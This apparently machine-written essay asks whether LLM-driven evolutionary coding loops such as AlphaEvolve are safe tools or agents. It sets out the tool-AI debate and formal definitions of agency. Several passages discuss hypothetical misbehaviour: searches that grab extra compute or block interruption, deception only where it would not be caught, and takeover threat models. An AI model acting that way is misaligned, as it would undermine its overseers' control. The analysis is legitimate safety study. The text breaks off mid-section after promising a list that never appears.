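# Are evolutionary coding loops built on language models safe non-agentic tools?

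## What is an evolutionary coding loop, and why might it count as a safe tool?

An evolutionary coding loop is a system in which a language model proposes programs and a piece of code called the evaluator runs and scores them. The high-scoring programs then go into the prompts for the next proposals. The best-known example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It has produced new mathematical constructions and faster code for Google's computers. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use it since July 2026.

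People disagree about how to classify such a loop. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) quotes engineers at the payments company Klarna, who ran AlphaEvolve for three weeks on the software that trains one of their machine-learning models. The loop went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs and produced rewrites that the engineers thought none of them would have tried. On one view, such a system is a tool, because it produces outputs for a person to consider and does not itself act on the world to reach a goal. On another, it is closer to an agent, a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes they bring about.

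The developers' vocabulary does not settle whether AlphaEvolve is an agent or a tool, so it is more useful to look at what the system does. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), uses the word "agent" throughout. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), which reports using the system on 67 mathematical problems, also calls it an agent, but describes it as a tool and, at its core, a search algorithm as well.

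### One iteration, step by step

A small geometry problem serves as the example here. The task is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles may differ in size. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, give the exact conditions. If circle i has its center at (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, the aim is to maximize r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₆ subject to

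- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ and rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ for every circle (it stays inside the square);
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair (they do not overlap).

A fair answer is easy to work out by hand. A five-by-five grid of circles with radius 0.1 has radii that sum to 2.5, and a 26th circle in one of the gaps adds about 0.041. The circles cannot cover more area than the square has, so the sum cannot exceed √(26/π), or about 2.877. Nobody has proved where the maximum lies between these two values. Before AlphaEvolve, the best known sum was 2.634.

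The user supplies the evaluator and a starting program, which may be crude. Comments in the starting program mark which parts the loop may change. In the *Escher-Loop* (2026) version of the circle task, a candidate program must return 26 centers and 26 radii. The evaluator checks the conditions above, and the score is the sum of the radii.

A third component, the controller, is an ordinary program that ties the others together. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, the white paper on the system, print its loop as six lines of pseudocode:

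1. `parent_program, inspirations = database.sample()`. The controller draws one program to improve, the parent, from the archive of programs that already have scores. It also draws a few others as inspiration. Better programs come up more often, but the archive keeps some variety on purpose. It borrows from two older methods in evolutionary computing: one keeps the best program of each of many different kinds, and the other lets several populations evolve mostly apart.
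2. `prompt = prompt_sampler.build(parent_program, inspirations)`. The controller assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, standing instructions and any background that the user has added. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reproduces the standing instructions for the circle task from an open version of the loop. They cast the model as an expert on packing problems, give 2.635 as the sum that AlphaEvolve reached, and include hints, for instance that dense packings often have hexagonal patterns and that the edges of the square make perfect symmetry a poor bet.
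3. `diff = llm.generate(prompt)`. The generator, in this case a language model, answers with an edit: an exact stretch of the parent's code and the new code to put in its place. The circle prompt in *Helix* (2026) forbids rewriting the whole program. AlphaEvolve's users can allow complete rewrites where the code is short.
4. `child_program = apply_diff(parent_program, diff)`. The controller makes the replacement. This is plain text substitution and involves no model.
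5. `results = evaluator.execute(child_program)`. The evaluator runs the new program and returns one or more numbers, where higher is better. Many users put cheap tests first, so that faulty candidates drop out before the expensive ones.
6. `database.add(child_program, results)`. The new program enters the archive with its score, and a later iteration may draw it as a parent. The chain of parents that leads from a program back to the starting program is its lineage.

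AlphaEvolve runs many of these iterations in parallel. The 2025 version used two Google models as generators. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro produced occasional better ones.

*OpenEvolve* (Sharma, 2025) shows how a program changes over such a run on the circle problem. The starting program put one large circle in the middle and the rest in rings around it. By generation 10 the rings were still there but the numbers had improved, with a central circle of radius 0.1675 and six neighbors of radius 0.1035. By generation 100 the circles stood in staggered rows of five and six instead of rings. The final program passed the conditions to a standard numerical optimization routine from a public software library and returned the result, instead of listing positions itself. The evolved program was thus a small search procedure. AlphaEvolve's users often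 ask for such programs on purpose, in what they call search mode.

AlphaEvolve raised the record for 26 circles from 2.634 to about 2.6359. FICO, a company that sells optimization software, then reported a sum of 2.63591551 from its general-purpose solver, against 2.63586275 for AlphaEvolve. This is a vendor's comparison and the margin is tiny, but Berthold and colleagues, some of whom work for FICO, have since found many new best solutions to packing problems with the same solver and an open-source one. Nobody calls a numerical solver an agent, although it does at least as well on the same objective. For the calculator question, this suggests that a high score is poor evidence of agency. If an evolutionary coding loop differs from a solver in a way that matters for safety, the difference must come from the language model inside it, or from the much wider range of things a program can do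 compared with a list of coordinates.

### From FunSearch to a commercial product

AlphaEvolve's approach of searching among programs comes from FunSearch, a system that Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023. An ordinary local search on the circle problem would nudge one circle, keep the change if the sum went up, and repeat millions of times. FunSearch instead changes the program that produces the object. A call to a language model takes much more computation than a nudge, so the search can try far fewer candidates. Georgiev and colleagues explain that this may still be worthwhile because many of the objects mathematicians look for have short descriptions as code, while the countless mediocre near-solutions where a local search gets stuck often have none. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points can be picked from a certain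 kind of grid without taking three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins.

AlphaEvolve keeps the same basic loop at a larger scale. The comparison below follows Novikov and colleagues.

| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function, 10–20 lines at most | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
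| Language models | Small; larger ones did not help | The strongest available; they do help |
| Running one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, results, instructions, background |
| Scores to maximize | One | One or several |

Two of these changes matter for safety. A person can read 20 lines of Python in a few minutes, but not several hundred. And a search that succeeds with a thousandth of the samples must get more from each one, so presumably more of the work happens inside the language model, where it is harder to inspect.

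AlphaEvolve, the larger system, was tested on over 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where 49 had been the best for 56 years.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* lists FunSearch as "legacy". AlphaEvolve was at first available only inside Google and to selected outsiders. Google opened a private preview in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and released it generally on July 9, 2026. In the commercial version, the customer runs the evaluator. The customer's machine requests candidate programs from Google's service, tests them, and sends back the scores.

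Sharma built OpenEvolve, an open copy, soon after the white paper came out, and anyone can now install it with a single command. The Japanese company Sakana AI released a more efficient loop under an open license. *ShinkaEvolve* reports that this loop beat AlphaEvolve's 26-circle result with only 150 samples, partly because it discards near-copies of old programs before testing them. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is another open version. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a minimal loop that set ten new records for packing between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $28. Any judgment about the safety of these loops therefore has to cover their use by hobbyists as well as by Google.

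### How reinforcement learning differs

The usual way to make a model better at a task with an automatic score is reinforcement learning. The model attempts the task, a reward function scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input, and a large language model has billions of them. For the circle problem, the model would write a batch of packing programs, the reward function would score each by the sum of the radii, the training algorithm would adjust the weights slightly, and the altered model would write the next batch. The result is a different model, which carries whatever tendencies the reward happened to reinforce into its next task, where the evaluator may be absent. An evolutionary coding loop doesn't change the weights.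 It produces an archive of programs, and the model responds to later requests as if the run had never happened. However, developers commonly use reinforcement learning to train the language models that later serve as generators.

### The case for calling it a safe tool

The case for treating the loop as a safe tool rests on five properties: a person writes the objective, the controller is a fixed program, the model's weights are frozen, each call to the model is short and bounded, and the output is code that a person can read. A defender of the loop can argue from these as follows. An AI agent is dangerous when it chooses actions for their effects on the world and its goals are not the ones people wanted. In the loop, a few lines of ordinary code choose a text file using a score that a person defined. The file does nothing outside the test environment until somebody decides to use it.

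The first property is easy to see in the circle problem, where the objective is a single sum and leaves little room for misunderstanding. Novikov and colleagues say that, in general, the human defines the "what" and AlphaEvolve works out the "how". Most practical objectives are harder to specify. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that steered AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. So a person writes the objective, but often without knowing at the outset what it should contain. AlphaEvolve also lets users add scores from a language model for qualities that are hard to compute, such as a program's simplicity, and part of the objective is then a model's judgment.

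The controller is fixed in the sense that its code does not change during a run, whatever the generator writes. An engineer can read the rule it uses to choose parents. However, AlphaEvolve has an option that lets the language model suggest instructions for its own prompts, and these instructions evolve in a separate archive alongside the programs. ShinkaEvolve shifts its calls toward whichever of several language models has been most useful so far. The rules for these adjustments are fixed, but the adjustments make the course of a run depend more on text that models have written and on how well the models have done.

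Because the model's weights are frozen, a run whose evaluator rewards the wrong thing produces bad programs, which someone can delete, but doesn't change the model. This holds for one run at a time. Novikov and colleagues call it a natural next step to consider training later models on what the loop has achieved, which would carry its results into those models' weights.

Short calls leave the generator little room for a long plan. It receives a prompt, returns an edit, and keeps no memory of the exchange. A plan that stretched over several calls would have to pass through the archive, where people can look at it. But the programs that the model writes can run for much longer. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 hours of computing to test a single candidate. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, candidates ran directly on Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers.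 In some newer loops, the generator is itself an agent that works for longer than a single call and can run its own code.

Google's staff stress readable output more than any other property. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, tells customers that they will get human-readable code back. Google's engineers preferred an evolved program to a reinforcement-learning system for scheduling work in data centers partly because they could understand and debug it. Dmitrii Batkovich, of the software company JetBrains, says in Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius that JetBrains engineers are still in charge of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. If people use the loop this way, it fits the definition of a tool well. But readability varies. Georgiev and colleagues found that programs from search mode were not easy to interpret,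 even where the mathematical object they produced was simple to check.

Readable code also makes a more cautious policy possible. Under a study-only strategy, people read what an AI system produces to learn from it, but deploy neither the system nor its outputs. Commercial users mostly want to deploy the outputs. The last of Google Cloud's four steps for working with AlphaEvolve is to put the resulting algorithm directly into production.

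## Why were tools thought safer than agents, and what did critics reply?

The case for treating an evolutionary coding loop as a safe tool goes back to May 2012, before such loops were built on language models. That month Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of highly capable AI. The institute expected such an AI to be an agent with goals of its own, and wanted to work out how to give it good ones. Karnofsky thought the institute had overlooked a simpler option, which he called "tool AI".

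### Karnofsky's map software

His example was Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a repost of the relevant part of the critique, describes how the software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software uses the score to compare routes and doesn't try to raise it by influencing the user, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

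As Karnofsky defines it, a tool calculates which action would maximize some parameter P, given a set of data D, and then summarizes the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and other options that score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. All of the tool's safety comes from reporting the result instead of acting on it, and Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all modern software. A tool could still misread a question and rank a bad answer first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception.

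Karnofsky also considered the objection that a system may need to collect more data, which is itself an action. He replied that a tool takes its data as given and can recommend collecting more. Another objection was that very capable AI would come from programs that rewrite their own code, and that this process would end in an agent. He replied that people could put a tool through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool. An evolutionary coding loop with a fixed number of samples works roughly this way, although it usually improves some other program rather than itself.

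Karnofsky once wrote his idea as a few lines of code that go through every possible action, predict its outcome, calculate how good that outcome would be, and report the best action. The circle-packing loop looks similar, with candidate programs as the actions and the sum of the radii as the measure of goodness. But no loop can try every program, so a language model chooses which ones to try. The loop also runs each program instead of predicting what it would do. This makes the score more trustworthy, but it also means that the loop executes thousands of candidates before a person has looked at any of them, whereas Karnofsky's tool shows its options first. For circle packing this hardly matters, since a candidate only has to return a list of numbers. In general, the safety of this step depends on how well the test environment is sealed off.

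### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, answered in June 2012 with *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He left open whether a system that only proposes plans might turn out to be the best choice, but he denied that making one safe would be simple.

One reason is that real programs can't go through all possible actions. Counting the moves in a given solution to a Rubik's Cube is easy, but it took about 30 years of mathematics and computing to find a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and that method doesn't always find the shortest solution. A search for a hard answer therefore returns a good answer that was easy for the algorithm to reach, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the goal. In a coding loop, the user writes the evaluator, but the language model's training strongly influences which programs the loop produces.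 Two programs with the same score can differ in anything the evaluator doesn't measure, such as how they handle unusual inputs.

Producing the summary is also harder than it sounds. When a chess computer recommends a pawn move, its reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as promised. The designers could reward the system for making its plans understandable, but then it would be optimizing what people believe. Yudkowsky takes an example from a commenter, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells the patient that death is certain because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which would get rid of the disease at no cost.

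Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, focused his reply, *Tools versus agents*, on the tool's summaries of its plans. He argued that a disastrous plan would rarely be labeled as one. It would be a series of innocent-looking steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. People choosing among plans would depend on the tool's descriptions, so a bad rule for writing descriptions could do as much damage as a bad goal. Armstrong concluded that a tool was only slightly safer than a free agent.

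These objections have little force against a loop that packs circles. Yudkowsky listed four parts of Karnofsky's tool that nobody had explained how to build: a grasp of what the user wants, a model of the world that predicts effects, a way to find good plans without trying them all, and a way to explain the result. In the circle problem, the user writes down the exact objective, and running the program replaces predicting its effects. The language model does much of the work of finding good solutions. The evaluator checks that the circles don't overlap, so nobody needs an explanation to know that they don't. The difficulties return outside mathematics. A test score for a program that schedules data center work only predicts how well the program will do in a real data center, and an engineer who asks a language model to explain 300 lines of evolved code is again trusting a summary.

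### Bostrom's argument about search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the worry about search more general. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, agrees that a spreadsheet is safe partly because it has no ambitions, and asks whether something so passive could also be generally intelligent. His doubt comes from how software handles problems that its programmers don't know how to solve. They specify what counts as success and leave the program to search for a solution. He sees two ways for this to go wrong. The first concerns the answer:

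1. For tasks that nobody knows how to do, useful software must search for solutions that meet a formal criterion.
2. Some solutions meet the criterion in a harmful way that its author never intended.
3. A sufficiently powerful and general search can find them.
4. The software, or a user who trusts it, puts the solution into practice.

It follows that the answer can cause a catastrophe although nobody built an agent. The second concerns the search:

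5. A sophisticated search plans its own work, including where to look, what data to gather and how to use its computers.
6. Getting more computers, or stopping people from interrupting, can make it likelier that the search succeeds in time.
7. The software carries out its work plan without asking anyone.

So harm can also come before there is an answer to review.

Bostrom supports the claim that searches find unintended solutions with examples from older evolutionary algorithms, which did not use language models. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe one experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without capacitors, which engineers would have considered essential. The winning circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers in the laboratory,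 then amplified them. Selection among living things can produce similar surprises. Biologists who bred flour beetles for smaller populations got lower fertility and slower development, as one might expect, but also more cannibalism.

An evolutionary coding loop satisfies premise 1. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the evaluator. It fails for the circle problem, because any valid arrangement of circles is harmless. It will often hold for commercial tasks, given how long experts have needed to find the right constraints. Premise 4 holds whenever a customer puts the winning program into production.

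Premise 3 is harder to judge. Bostrom thought that the search methods of 2014 were harmless because they were weak, and that the "danger zone" began with methods that start to amount to general intelligence. To plan a world takeover, a program would probably need a picture of the world about as rich as a normal adult's. The algorithm behind the evolved radio had no such picture. Developers train today's language models on a large part of what people have written, so lack of knowledge is now a much weaker safeguard. The remaining safeguard is the narrowness of the task. Knowledge of politics doesn't help a program place circles, and the program can't use that knowledge if it can't reach anything outside its test environment.

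The second danger fits a simple coding loop less well. The controller draws parents by a fixed rule and cannot decide to look for more computers, so premise 5 is mostly false of such a loop. Premise 5 becomes more plausible when the generator is itself an agent. But something like premise 7 is true even of simple loops, because the evaluator runs candidates that nobody has read. If a candidate scored better by taking extra memory or processors during its test, the controller would draw it as a parent more often, even if no part of the loop had planned this.

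Bostrom also says that an untrustworthy system is still useful when answers are hard to find but easy to check, as with mathematical proofs. Circle packing is such a problem. If checking takes a lot of work, people can check a random sample of the answers. Sampling doesn't help with answers that nobody could verify, since a deceptive system might be honest only where it expects people could catch it lying.

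He himself recommended building agents on purpose, with their goals kept separate from their beliefs, so that programmers would know where to inspect the goals. A coding loop partly achieves this. Its explicit objective is in the evaluator, where anyone with access can read it, but any tendencies the generator has are in the model's weights, which are much harder to inspect.

### Branwen: agents will win anyway

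Even if tools are safer, people may not keep using them. Yudkowsky disputed Karnofsky's picture of software that waits for a person's approval, pointing out that computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without asking, and that trading programs place orders within microseconds. The independent writer Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools economically and in intelligence.

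The economic claim rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's decisions take up a fraction f of the total time, making everything else infinitely fast speeds up the whole by a factor of at most 1/f. A trading firm whose human overseer accounts for half of the delay can at most double its speed by making the other steps faster. Branwen's other example is chess played by teams of people and computers. At first the people chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 they increasingly affected the results mainly by making mistakes.

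Evolutionary coding loops already show this pressure. Klarna's run generated nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, or about one every five minutes, day and night. If an engineer had to approve each candidate before the next, the loop could go only as fast as the engineer. To avoid this delay, people only write the evaluator at the start and review the winner at the end. A person therefore decides whether to accept the final program, but doesn't make the thousands of choices that led to it. Branwen's argument implies that the final review will shrink as well. JetBrains engineers told Google that they still controlled the review and the release, which is evidence that the final review hasn't disappeared.

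Branwen's second claim is that agents are better even at pure thinking, because they choose what data to learn from and what to compute. In one simplified learning problem, the number of examples a system needs to reach an error rate of ε is proportional to 1/ε if the examples are random, but to log(1/ε) if the system picks them itself. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes 100 times as many random examples, but only twice as many chosen ones. Similarly, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned to predict human moves from a fixed set of games and reached professional level. It became superhuman only by playing against itself, which took it to positions that no human game contained.

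Branwen's examples are good evidence that adaptive choices improve performance, but they are "actions" only in a very broad sense. They include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to process, and a training algorithm's choice of how much to adjust each weight. Branwen connects these to actions in the outside world by arguing that there is no sharp boundary between an algorithm and its environment, and that a system that controls more layers can do more. That may be right, but a system can make many internal choices without access to anything outside.

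On this account, a coding loop is already more than a static tool, because it uses the scores so far to choose what to try next. The account also implies that developers will keep handing more choices to the loop. ShinkaEvolve shifts calls among language models and AlphaEvolve evolves its prompts, which are both small steps in this direction.

Branwen even doubts that Google Maps is a good example of a tool. Drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic, and Google collects data on the new traffic and on people's use of the service. Branwen is sure that Google constantly runs tests to increase that use. The map, the company and the drivers together then behave like an agent with a hidden objective. The same could happen to a coding loop if developers trained later generators on its successes.

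### Drexler: optimization without an agent

The engineer K. Eric Drexler came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from AI research and development, which consists of many tasks that separate systems can automate one by one. Each system provides a service by performing a task and delivering a result. The tasks include developing new services, so together the systems could match a general intelligence without any single system pursuing goals across all the tasks. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services". In this model, agents are one kind of product that the services can supply, and progress doesn't depend on them.

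An evolutionary coding loop is close to what Drexler had in mind. It is a bounded service that produces programs, and people can use it to improve other AI systems. Several parts of his report are relevant to the earlier objections.

Drexler holds that strong optimization for a bounded task constrains a system by sharpening its focus on that task. Bostrom, by contrast, expects trouble from search as it becomes more powerful. Drexler could be right about evolved programs when extra behavior lowers their score. If the evaluator limits running time, for example, code that does anything besides packing circles uses up time and scores lower. But code that has no effect on the score can survive for many generations.

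On manipulation, Drexler distinguishes advice that would work if people followed it from advice that gets people to follow it. A system can optimize for the first without the second, and most coding loops do so by default because the evaluator scores how well a program runs, regardless of whether an engineer would find it persuasive. The separation weakens when users also have a language model score qualities such as simplicity, because a program can then score higher by looking simple to the model.

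Drexler argues that oversight need not slow research down, because people can guide and monitor it from outside its central loop. This fairly describes how people use AlphaEvolve, and it partly answers the argument from Amdahl's law.

Drexler warned that services could still empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behavior needed further study. According to *Book Review* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, he assumed somebody would eventually build a dangerous agent, and hoped people would by then have highly capable services to help contain it. A commenter on *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later statement in which he wrote that such agents could emerge "with relative ease, and perhaps unavoidably".

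Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has objected that some valuable work, such as running a company, doesn't divide into bounded tasks that a system can practice. Nobody can train a system on thousands of complete careers as a chief executive, so a system that did the job well would need general skills learned elsewhere, and it would look more like a unified agent than a bundle of services. The objection applies less to program search, where a loop can test a candidate thousands of times, but it has proved partly right about the need for general skills. *Book Review* illustrated Drexler's view with Google Translate and AlphaGo, two separate systems that nobody had a reason to merge, whereas today's coding loops generate programs with general-purpose language models that can also translate, hold a conversation and plan. Drexler did allow for services with broad knowledge and a narrow task,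 and a coding loop may be the clearest case of one. It is still unclear whether assigning a general model a narrow task keeps it from acting outside that task.

### What each view predicts

None of these writers was discussing AlphaEvolve, so the predictions below are extrapolations from their arguments.

| View | What it predicts for a coding loop | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Wrong answers, but no deception and no harm until a person acts on the result | A loop that does damage or misleads its users before anyone deploys a program |
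| Yudkowsky | Different generators give different programs for the same evaluator, and better programs are harder to explain | Programs that stay easy to understand as their scores rise |
| Bostrom | Stronger generators find more unintended ways to score well, and eventually interfere with the search | Stronger generators that exploit flawed evaluators less often |
| Branwen | Loops that control more of their own search win, and people review less | Simple loops with fixed rules that keep up at the same cost |
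| Drexler | More optimization makes programs more specialized, and separate bounded parts are enough | Evolved programs that pursue aims or have abilities their task doesn't require |

Bostrom and Drexler disagree most sharply, but each could be right about a different evaluator. Drexler's prediction holds only if the evaluator penalizes whatever the task does not require. Bostrom's requires only that the evaluator leave out something people care about, and such evaluators are much easier to write.

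## Does the loop meet the definitions of an agent?

The debate over tool AI used the word "agent" fairly loosely. Researchers have since proposed more exact definitions, and a coding loop meets some but not others. A standard loop has a controller that follows fixed rules and a generator with frozen weights. Circle packing is again the example.

Google's use of the word "agent" doesn't settle whether the loop is one. Google Cloud describes AlphaEvolve as a "specialized AI coding agent" and also lists it in a table of optimization methods, along with the simplex method and simulated annealing. In this usage, an agent is roughly any system that combines a language model with some kind of action, and running a candidate program counts as an action. Calling AlphaEvolve an agent in this sense leaves open whether it pursues any effect outside its test environment, which matters much more for safety.

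### Selection and control

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people use the word "optimizer" for two different things. A selection process builds an option, gets feedback on it and tries again, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one attempt, and the world responds as it acts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile. It flies only one path, so it can't try many and keep the best, and every turn affects which turns are possible later.

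The circle-packing loop is mostly a selection process. A failed candidate only uses up some computing time. A program that lists fixed coordinates gets the same score whether it is tested tenth or ten-thousandth. The choice of parent affects what the generator is likely to write next, but Demski regards this as ordinary local search, because every other program is still available.

AlphaEvolve's search mode is a partial exception. Each candidate receives the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it, so the same candidate can score well or badly depending on what came before it. Novikov and colleagues found that early winners were often good at making large gains from a crude start, and later ones at fine adjustments. Earlier choices change the value of later ones, as in a control process, although a user can always restart the run.

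The time and compute each test takes also matter. If tests took none, a search could try everything. The more they take, the more carefully the process has to choose each attempt. In the extreme case, it gets only one attempt and is purely a matter of control. AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch did, so it is a step toward that extreme.

Demski connects the distinction to agency with a series of examples, from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A chess program is a control process because every move in a real game counts, but it picks its moves by searching. Demski finds this combination clearly agent-like, and thinks that things become agent-like somewhat earlier in the series. A coding loop also searches, but the programs it tries don't count in the way that moves in a real game do. The choice of program counts when the people using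 the loop install one scheduling program in one data center and live with the result. A company and its loop together therefore resemble a chess program more than the loop alone does.

### Moving toward a target despite disturbance

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system by how the whole system behaves. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. One example is a program that computes the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next steps correct it and the program still arrives at 1.41421. Bouncing billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

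The coding loop fits this definition well. It can start from many different programs, and its targets are programs that return very good packings. If an engineer deleted the ten best programs halfway through a run, the loop would probably reach a similar score again, perhaps with a different arrangement of circles.

Flint also asks how clearly the part that optimizes can be separated from the part that changes, and how small a modification would give the system a new target. A robot that moves a vase is clearly separate from the vase, and a small modification would give it a new target. A tree, which he considers an optimizing system but not an agent, has no separate part that optimizes, and giving it a new target would mean changing the DNA in all its cells. The coding loop is like the robot. The archive holds what changes, the other components do the optimizing, and editing one line of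 the evaluator is enough to set a new target.

But the loop withstands only certain kinds of disturbance. Flint imagines a ball rolling down into a valley. If somebody puts up a barrier, the ball stops, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over. A standard coding loop behaves like the ball without the robot. If the language model's provider cuts off access, or an engineer reduces the number of samples, the controller has no rule for getting around the obstacle and the run ends. This difference is important because much of the worry about agents is that they might resist being switched off.

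*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines agency more broadly, as observable behavior that consistently steers outcomes toward specific targets despite obstacles. A chess program qualifies if it heads for checkmate whatever its opponent does, whether or not it wants to win. *The AI Risk Spectrum* considers current AI systems tools because they don't maintain objectives across interactions. That description fits a single call to a language model but not the loop, whose evaluator applies the same objective across thousands of calls. But a definition this broad probably also covers the numerical solver that beat AlphaEvolve at packing circles, so meeting it doesn't show that the loop is more dangerous than a solver.

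### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently, which researchers can test by experiment. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe. A company that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

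Their worked example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If an experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9, these two results swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change goes left.

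To make this exact, Kenton and colleagues separate events, such as the mouse's move, from the mechanisms behind them, such as the rule by which the mouse chooses or the odds of finding cheese on each side. An event D is a decision, and an event U is its goal, if two conditions hold:

1. The mechanism behind D responds to changes in the mechanism behind U, even when U no longer affects anything else.
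2. That response disappears when D can no longer affect anything.

The first condition separates a goal from a mere means. The mouse normally takes account of the ice, but it would stop doing so if its position had no effect on whether it got the cheese. The second condition rules out responses unrelated to the consequences of the decision.

For circle packing, let D be the program the loop returns and S its score. Suppose a factory uses the program's pattern to cut 26 metal discs from each square sheet, and let W be the factory's profit.

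An experimenter could change the evaluator's formula from the sum of the radii to the sum of their squares, which rewards the total area of the circles. The simple grid solution, with 25 circles of radius 0.1 and a small one in a gap, scores about 0.252 on the new formula. A single circle of radius 0.5 with one circle of radius 0.086 in each corner already scores 0.279, even if the other 21 circles are tiny. Under the old formula, this arrangement scores at most about 1.75, while the grid scores 2.54. A loop with the new evaluator will therefore tend to produce quite different programs. The loop is partly random, so the experimenter would have to compare many runs under each formula to test this.

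The first condition holds for the score. The second does too, because if the evaluator gave every program the same score, the formula would have nothing to reward and the loop would stop responding to the score. By this test, the loop is an agent whose goal is the score.

We can next keep the evaluator the same and change what happens at the factory. For example, the price of small discs might collapse, or the metal might crack when discs are too close together. The evaluator still adds up the radii, the controller still draws parents by their scores, and the loop still produces the same kinds of programs. It doesn't try to help or harm the factory. So with respect to W, the loop is no more an agent than the rock is.

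People can restore the missing link between the factory and the programs. If a manager notices the cracked sheets and adds a minimum distance between circles to the evaluator, the programs will change because of what happened in the factory. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about thermostats. A thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

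The same reasoning distinguishes the loop from the program it produces. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement-learning training process as an agent, but generally not the trained system, because it stops adapting once its weights are frozen. The delivered packing program doesn't adapt either. A single model call is harder to classify. If the prompt doesn't mention the new formula, the generator has little information about it except the scores in the prompt. If the prompt explains the formula, the generator will probably write different code, much as a person would if told about it.

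Kenton and colleagues add that the result of their test depends on which variables the analyst includes. If a diagram leaves out the real goal, the test labels an intermediate variable as the goal. A claim that a coding loop is or isn't an agent therefore has to specify which effects it is about.

### When the evaluator measures the real world

The factory made no difference because it came after the evaluator. In other tasks, the evaluation includes part of the world. For example, a loop that evolves a program for assigning jobs to machines in a data center could get its scores in several ways.

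The situation is almost the same when engineers write a simulator from a fixed specification. The loop responds to the simulator, and changes in the real data center don't affect it.

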